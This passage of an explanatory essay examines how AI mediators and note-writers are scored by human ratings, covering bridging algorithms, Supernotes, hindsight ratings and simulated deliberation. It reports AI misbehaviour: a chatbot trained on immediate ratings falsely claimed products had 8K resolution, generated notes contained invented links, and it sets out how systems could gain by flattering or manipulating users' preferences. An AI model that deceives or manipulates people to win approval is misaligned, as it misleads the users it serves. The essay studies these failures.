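The constant $m$ is the same for all ratings, and $i_u$ reflects how generously user $u$ rates notes in general. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that comes from how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so users don't have to report their politics.

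Suppose users have viewpoints of +1 or −1, leaving out $m$ and $i_u$ for simplicity. Users at +1 rate a partisan note 0.9 and users at −1 rate it 0.1, while both groups rate a neutral note 0.6. The partisan note then has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, and the neutral note has a helpfulness score of 0.6 and no slant. If four-fifths of the raters are at +1, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.74 against 0.6, but the neutral note still has the higher helpfulness score.

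Revel and Pénigaud point out that a bridging text need not represent many people. A statement supported by 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans counts as more bridging than one supported by 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans, even though about two-thirds of people do not support the first statement. In their extreme case, 100 Democrats all agree with each other and so do 100 Republicans, except that one Democrat and one Republican share a couple of views. A bridging method could present those views as common ground. They also suspect that the Community Notes calculation can find two opposed camps in ratings that contain none.

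#### AI-written notes

X displays a proposed note only if it wins enough support from both sides. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note had none that qualified. They built a system, closely modelled on the 2022 mediator, to write notes that would. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts that combine the existing notes on a post. A model trained on 2.1 million real ratings then predicts how each member of a random jury of users would rate each draft, and the bridging formula combines these predictions.

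Before the jury's verdict, the system removes drafts that break its rules. A separate prompt checks for argumentative language, speculation and opinion, and the software rejects drafts that are too long or contain a link that was not in the original notes. About 8 per cent of drafts failed because of invalid links, most of which were truncated and a few invented. These filters are a useful model for mediators because they reject a draft that breaks a rule, however high its approval score would be.

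In a test with 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, participants preferred the AI-written note to the best existing one 75 per cent of the time. Much of that advantage came from combining several notes into one. De and colleagues ran a smaller test to isolate the effect of the simulated jury. Participants preferred the jury's choice to a draft picked at random from the same generator 61.5 per cent of the time.

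The predicted scores seem to have been too high. De and colleagues tested only notes with a predicted bridging score above 0.4, the level at which X displays a note. When they calculated the scores from participants' actual ratings, the AI-written notes averaged 0.32, above the existing notes' 0.24 but below the threshold. The participants were paid survey-takers rather than the platform's usual raters, which may explain some of the gap. But one would also expect a shortfall after choosing the highest of 100 imperfect predictions.

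Neither test measured whether the notes were true. Participants rated the AI-written notes higher for the quality of their sources, but De and colleagues leave checking whether each source supports its claim to future work. In their main example, the AI-written note says that President Biden lacks the authority to cancel medical debt, and cites a Supreme Court ruling about student loans. People on both sides might find that helpful without noticing that the ruling was about a different kind of debt. De and colleagues acknowledge that some of the notes the system draws on may be inaccurate, and a combined note could repeat their errors in more neutral language.

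Bridging offers some protection against falsehoods that suit one side, because the other side has a motive to object, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides believe.

### Ratings that rise for the wrong reason

None of these rules prevents flattery that pleases everyone. As in the high-street example, a compliment that pleases every member equally raises the result under all three welfare rules and raises the bridging score. In a ranked vote, everyone places the flattering version above the plain one, so any rule that respects a unanimous preference has to choose the flattering version over the plain one.

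The guarantee for slates can also require flattery, because it compares a slate with every statement that anyone could write. Suppose the three residents who want the high street closed would rate a plain call for closure 6 and a version that praises their public spirit 6.5. A slate with the plain version then fails the test, because those three are half the group and would prefer the other version. The guarantee protects groups from neglect by taking their ratings at face value, even when flattery has raised them.

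Flattery aimed at one side gains less under bridging than under averaging. In the partisan note example, raising the first group's rating from 0.9 to 1 would lift the average by 0.08 but the helpfulness score by only 0.05, because the formula counts half of the 0.1 increase as slant.

Bridging has the opposite effect on persuasion. If one-sided arguments raised the second group's rating of the partisan note from 0.1 to 0.5, the average would again rise by only 0.08, because that group is a fifth of the raters, but the helpfulness score would rise by 0.2. Rules that give dissenters more weight also reward a mediator more for changing dissenters' minds. Max-min is the extreme case, because only the least satisfied person's rating counts. Whether a real system would exploit this depends on what its generator writes.

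Vagueness is the only failure on which the rules clearly differ in theory. Max-min favours a text that nobody minds over one that most people want, while a slate of clear positions makes such a text much less necessary. In practice, vagueness may be less of a danger than the examples suggest. Dong and colleagues measured broad support on Pol.is using a simple form of both bridging and max-min, and ambiguous statements scored no higher than precise ones.

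The question put to participants may matter more than the formula that combines their answers. Fish and colleagues' guarantee concerns how fully a statement captures a person's view, and a compliment or a new argument should affect how people rate this less than it affects whether they agree. But a resident can judge only how well the statements capture her own view. To learn whether five statements describe the other 99 people fairly, somebody has to compare the statements with what those people wrote.

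## Is approval given after reflection a better target?

Approval given after reflection is a better target than immediate approval when time or new information helps participants notice a fault they missed at first, such as a false claim or a disagreement hidden by vague wording. It protects much less against persuasion, because someone who has been permanently persuaded will still approve a month later. No published study seems to have trained a mediator on later approval, so the evidence comes from chatbots, theory and older forms of public deliberation.

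### Three ways to change the rating

Reflective endorsement is approval given after time, information or discussion. Developers can change the timing of the rating, what participants know when they give it, or the question they answer.

If a mediator's developers ask a participant to rate the same statement again a week later, without giving her new information, her pleasure at a compliment may have worn off, and the statement's arguments are no longer fresh in her mind. But she still cannot spot an error such as calling two objectors out of five "a few residents".

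A participant who reads the other four opinions, or talks to the people who wrote them, can see at once that "a few" was misleading.

A different question can separate a person's original view from her present one. She judges a policy when asked "Do you personally agree with this statement?", but compares two texts when asked "Does this statement represent the opinion you wrote?" with her own text beside it. If she opposed closing the high street until the mediator's arguments persuaded her, she can honestly say that she agrees with a statement supporting the closure and that it doesn't represent the opinion she wrote. Without her original text in view, "Does this represent me?" is ambiguous, because it could refer to her view before or after she read the arguments.

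Developers would learn more by testing the three changes separately than by combining them. If ratings fall after a week in which participants also read a briefing, the cause could be either the delay or the briefing.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

The most direct test of later ratings comes from online shopping. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Unlike the customers, the chatbots could see a full table of product features. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a rater sees a simulated outcome before judging the advice.

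A customer who rates the advice straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

$$\text{immediate} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight} = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome and $U(s)$ is its value to the customer. After the conversation, the customer assigns $s$ the probability $b(s)$, while a simulation without access to the conversation assigns it $w(s)$.

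Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A customer who leaves the conversation 90 per cent sure that a television is suitable expects a value of 0.8. If the simulation gives a 20 per cent chance that it is suitable, the hindsight value is −0.6. More confident advice could raise the customer's certainty to 99 per cent, but it could not change the simulation's estimate. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight therefore removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulation's errors.

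A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated both the customers and the outcomes, so no real customers took part in the training. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Training the chatbots on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction but pushed the real benefit to the customer below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave the false answer that two products had 8K resolution, while one trained on hindsight ratings correctly answered that none did.

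The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return their purchase. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the maximum for the lowest price.

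| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

First impressions did not distinguish the chatbots. The difference of 0.05 is far smaller than its margin of error, which works out at about 0.28. Developers who compared two versions of a mediator by immediate endorsement alone could miss an equally large difference in quality.

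However, the experiment was unusually well suited to hindsight. The researchers assigned each customer a requirement that the product either met or did not, and they could reveal which as soon as the customer had decided. The result is evidence for giving people information before they rate, but it provides little evidence about the effect of waiting.

### What a group could learn about its statement

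A group statement on the voting age has no such outcome to reveal, because it changes nothing by itself. Even if a government acted on it, the effects would take years to appear, and people would disagree about whether they were good. Nobody could observe what would have happened if the government hadn't acted.

People can still learn what they think of a policy from its consequences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States reformed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and expected years of extra life, which seemed reasonable until patients' experience raised doubts about its fairness to older people and other groups. Public consultations eventually led to a ten-factor formula that doctors and patients praised. The process took 20 years, which is far too long for training a mediator.

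Simulating consequences would be faster than waiting for real ones, but the results would be harder to trust than those of a simulated shop. A simulator of the minimum wage would have to predict the effect on jobs, which is often what participants dispute. The mediator could not influence the simulator's errors, but those errors could still bias its training. If the simulator always predicted heavy job losses, statements supporting a higher minimum wage would always receive worse hindsight ratings.

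How other people understand a group statement is one consequence that participants could observe within minutes. Before the second rating, a mediator could show each participant the other members' opinions, or how several outsiders had applied the statement to particular cases. The five people who had all endorsed "fairer" sentencing would then find out that they disagreed about what it meant. This kind of hindsight could help reveal vagueness and misdescription, but it would not undo persuasion, since a person who has adopted a new view would see nothing wrong with a statement that expresses it.

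### Which self should judge

By the time people give later approval, they may want different things than they did when they first wrote their opinions, and better information cannot solve that problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

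In a second example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. He rates being shown them at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. Suppose showing him nothing scores zero. If Bob rates each step as it happens, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that looks three steps ahead will convert him. If Bob instead rates the whole history at the end, a single step is enough, because by then he approves of having been converted.

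Carroll and colleagues write that judging a system by the preferences people end up with gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. They consider ordinary training on human feedback close to this case, because raters judge a text after it has affected them. People also rate their endorsement of a mediator's statement after it has affected them, and waiting a month to ask them doesn't change this.

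The resident from the earlier discussion of persuasion illustrates which problems a delayed rating can detect and which it misses. She starts at 2 on a scale from 0 (an open high street) to 10 (a closed one). A one-sided statement moves her to 4.5, while a plain one does not move her. As before, her rating is 7 minus the distance between the statement and her view.

| Which view counts | Plain statement, at 4 | One-sided statement, at 6 |
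|---|---|---|
| Her view before reading (2) | **5** | 3 |
| Her view straight after reading (2 or 4.5) | 5 | **5.5** |
| A month later, if half the change has faded (2 or 3.25) | **5** | 4.25 |
| A month later, if none of it has faded (2 or 4.5) | 5 | **5.5** |
| Her view after a balanced discussion without the mediator (3) | **6** | 4 |

Where a row gives two views, she holds the first after the plain statement and the second after the one-sided statement. The one-sided statement wins the delayed test whenever more than 80 per cent of her change of mind lasts. A reward model trained on such delayed ratings would learn to favour arguments with lasting effects, including both good arguments and falsehoods that nobody had corrected.

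AI persuasion can both last and improve people's beliefs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations would fail a test that rejected every lasting change of mind.

A longer wait can even add new incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that some influence takes several steps, or brings a reward only after an early loss, as with Bob. A system trained on immediate results has no incentive to attempt such influence. But immediate results can hide harm. Clickbait attracts readers now but makes them trust the website less later, so a system trained only on immediate results will choose it, while one trained on longer-term results may not. How long to wait therefore depends on which kind of influence worries the developer more.

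Judging a mediator only by people's earlier views would remove the reward for changing minds, but it would also preserve mistakes. Suppose a resident opposes the closure because she thinks ambulances could not get through, then learns that they could. A mediator that kept serving her first opinion would represent a view she no longer holds. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem "lock-in". They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in some cases the system could do nothing. They tested the rules on small invented examples, which can show that a rule can fail but not how often it would.

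Their most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI system at all. A looser version for a mediator would score each statement by the lower of two ratings, one based on the participant's original view and one on her later view. The plain statement would then score 5 and the one-sided statement 3, even if the persuasion were permanent. The resident who learned about ambulances would lose out, because a statement reflecting her new view would score low by her old one. Publishing both ratings would avoid that loss and show readers how much of a statement's support depended on a change of mind.

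### Briefings and discussion outside the mediator's control

People's views also change without a mediator, which gives another possible standard. In one of the eight rules, Carroll and colleagues judge an AI system by the preferences people would have developed without it. The last row of the table applies that idea. If a balanced discussion without the mediator would have moved the resident from 2 to 3, the plain statement scores 6 and the one-sided statement 4.

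Deliberative polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is a practical way to estimate such views. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, hold structured discussions and then repeat the survey. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, which summarizes Fishkin's work, these events typically involve 200 to 500 people, and about 70 per cent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters.

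To test a mediator against this standard, researchers could randomly assign some participants to a deliberative poll in which nobody reads the mediator's text, then compare the group statement with the positions those participants reached. If the mediated participants' views changed in the same direction and by about as much as the poll participants' views, the mediator's wording probably did not cause the change. If only the mediated participants' views changed, the statement would more likely be the cause.

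Judging a mediator by what people would have thought without it gives the mediator no credit for helping them think better. Discussion can also distort opinions, which may be independent of the mediator but depend on whoever spoke most. Tessler and colleagues note that confident speakers can dominate a citizens' assembly, and that research on assemblies has found both convergence and polarization, and both better and worse decisions.

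Someone also has to decide what counts as balanced. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, spread that power among several people by hearing testimony from a range of experts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI could act as an expert on call, perhaps drawing on sources vetted in advance, but warn that it might lead users towards predetermined conclusions. If the mediator's developers also supplied the briefing, one model's slant could affect both the briefing and the statement, so the later rating would no longer be an independent check.

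Using separate systems to moderate the discussion and write the statement would help. In a deliberative poll, the moderator mainly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone gets to speak. Gelauff and colleagues (2023), cited by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, found that participants rated discussions run by an automated moderator on Stanford University's platform about as highly as those run by people. An automated moderator could therefore run the discussion cheaply without helping to write the statement that participants later judge.

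### What later ratings cost

A Habermas Machine round takes about 15 minutes, and its designers present speed as one of its main advantages. Waiting a month for each rating would lose much of that speed during training. DeepMind trained the later system's generator in about three rounds, so a month's wait in each would add about three months. An assembly that already meets weekly could more easily ask about the first week's statements again in the third week.

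Some participants will not come back, which most affects measures that need responses from every member of a group. If each participant has an 80 per cent chance of returning, only about a third of five-person groups will return in full. Researchers could then say little about whether groups were unanimous or how satisfied their least satisfied members were.

Dropout can also inflate approval. Suppose 60 of 100 participants approve of their statement and 40 do not. If 80 per cent of the satisfied participants return and half of the dissatisfied ones do, 48 of the 68 who return will approve. Measured approval would rise from 60 to 71 per cent even though nobody had changed their mind. Researchers could detect some of this bias by comparing the first ratings of participants who returned with those of participants who did not.

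Delayed ratings are also noisier. Many participants in 2022 were inconsistent when they rated the same statement twice, so a rating that changed after a month might reflect thought, a news story or the same inconsistency. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need one comparison group that rated the statement twice in one sitting and another that waited without receiving new information.

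These costs are a much bigger obstacle to training than to evaluation. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model needs thousands of comparisons. An audit needs far fewer people. If the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 200 returning participants would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average fall of 0.3 points. Developers could keep training on immediate ratings and collect delayed ratings from a sample of participants to check whether their approval lasts.

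### Simulated reflection

Language models could supply the missing ratings in minutes, with no dropouts, by simulating the participants' discussion and their opinions afterward. But the simulated opinions would have to change as real people's do, and the best recent test suggests that they do not.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) compared human discussions with simulated ones. The human groups had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. For each person in 100 groups, Shao created an AI agent that started with the answer that person gave before the discussion. The agents could not see the correct answer or what the real participants had said. Shao ran them on one DeepSeek model, in both chat and reasoning modes.

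Among the 45 groups where every human had posted, 51 per cent of the human groups ended with identical answers, compared with 85 per cent for the agents in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. The gap looked larger across all 100 groups, with humans at 24 per cent, but about a fifth of the human participants had never posted, and their unchanged answers kept many groups from unanimity. Shao therefore emphasizes the 45-group comparison, although that choice came after the results were known. The comparison's margins of error are wide, at roughly 15 percentage points either way.

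The agents seem to have reached agreement in different ways in the two modes. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, agreement in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 per cent, which suggests that these agents were following one another. In reasoning mode it was still 91 per cent, so those agents mostly reached the same answer without discussion. In both modes, the people the agents were meant to represent had little influence on the outcome. Agents ended with the answer they had been given in only 35 per cent of cases in chat mode and 17 per cent in reasoning mode.

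Agreement was also not a sign of careful thought. Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". In reasoning mode, nearly every group still agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A mediator trained on simulated discussions like these would learn that people who talk things over usually end up agreeing. In at least a third of the groups, its training data would show unanimous agreement that real people would not have reached. The size of the error on political questions is unknown, because a logic puzzle has a correct answer that reasoners can converge on. The direction of the error is also uncertain, since Shao mentions a subjective task on which the agents converged too little.

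Simulating reflection is harder than simulating hindsight as *RLHS* does, because the model has to predict how a particular person will change her mind rather than whether a product meets a requirement. The 200 human customers confirmed that the chatbot trained with simulated hindsight served people better. Developers would need real delayed ratings to check predictions about reflection, so simulation might reduce the number of people who have to return to give them but could not safely replace them all.

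### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think better ratings would not fix the main fault, because deliberation should not aim at agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary end of a discussion, so a session counts as a failure if people finish it by recognizing that their positions are irreconcilable. On his reading of Habermas, people must be open to agreement for a discussion to be more than a contest of wills, but they need not reach it, and any result must remain open to challenge. A discussion can make a decision more legitimate even if no one changes their mind.

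In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the machine reduces deliberation to optimizing language. He thinks that disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and that a system designed to avoid them may create only an illusion of consensus. He also worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that participants lose their autonomy when they cannot contest how a system represents them.

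The developers reply that common ground need not mean agreement on a policy. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that a group statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would set the agenda for a later debate or vote. They also describe "meta-consensus", in which people who do not fully agree with an outcome still accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. People could then endorse a fair record of a disagreement they do not expect to resolve.

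Palomo Hernández is right that every Habermas Machine session ends with a single group text, but participants can reject it and keep their own views. Most groups in the first set of main sessions were still not unanimous at the end. He acknowledges that his analysis relies on the designers' published descriptions, because the system was not available to the public.

Sætra is right that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is weak evidence against his picture of people cut off from one another's values, but participants might not recognize subtle persuasion as pressure. The experiments also did not test his claim that friction between people is valuable, because the unmediated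 groups only read and rated one another's opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that trust built face to face may affect whether people later carry out what they agreed.

Later ratings could help test whether a consensus is illusory. If a statement has only covered over a conflict, participants' support for it should fall after they meet and discuss what it requires. If their support doesn't fall, the consensus was probably real. High ratings would not answer Volpe's objection, however, because people can approve of a text that they had no means of contesting. If each participant reflected alone, the process would also fail to meet Palomo Hernández's demand that citizens form their preferences by exchanging reasons with one another.

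The developers' reply depends heavily on the question that participants answer. Suppose the mediator in the high-street example writes that all five residents want access for deliveries and disabled drivers, that three want the street closed to cars, and that two do not. A supporter of closure who is asked whether she personally agrees might give this record a 5, because it is true but does not express her own view. If everyone did the same, its average would be 5, below the 5.4 for the majority's policy. If the residents instead saw all five opinions and rated how fairly each statement describes the group, they might give the record a 7 and the majority's policy a 3, because the policy leaves out two of them. These ratings are invented. The Habermas Machine's participants answered only the first kind of question, about whether they personally agreed.

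Developers could also require drafts to record disagreement, so that selecting for approval cannot remove it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every draft include a line naming unresolved conflicts of values. Drafts would be scored on endorsement and on how well they cover each cluster of opinion, and would lose points for omitting important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance on how much each part counts. Selection could still favour the draft that describes the conflict most mildly, but not one that leaves it out. Like the developers' reply, the proposal has not yet been tested with real groups, so it is unknown whether people would endorse such a record, either immediately or a month later.
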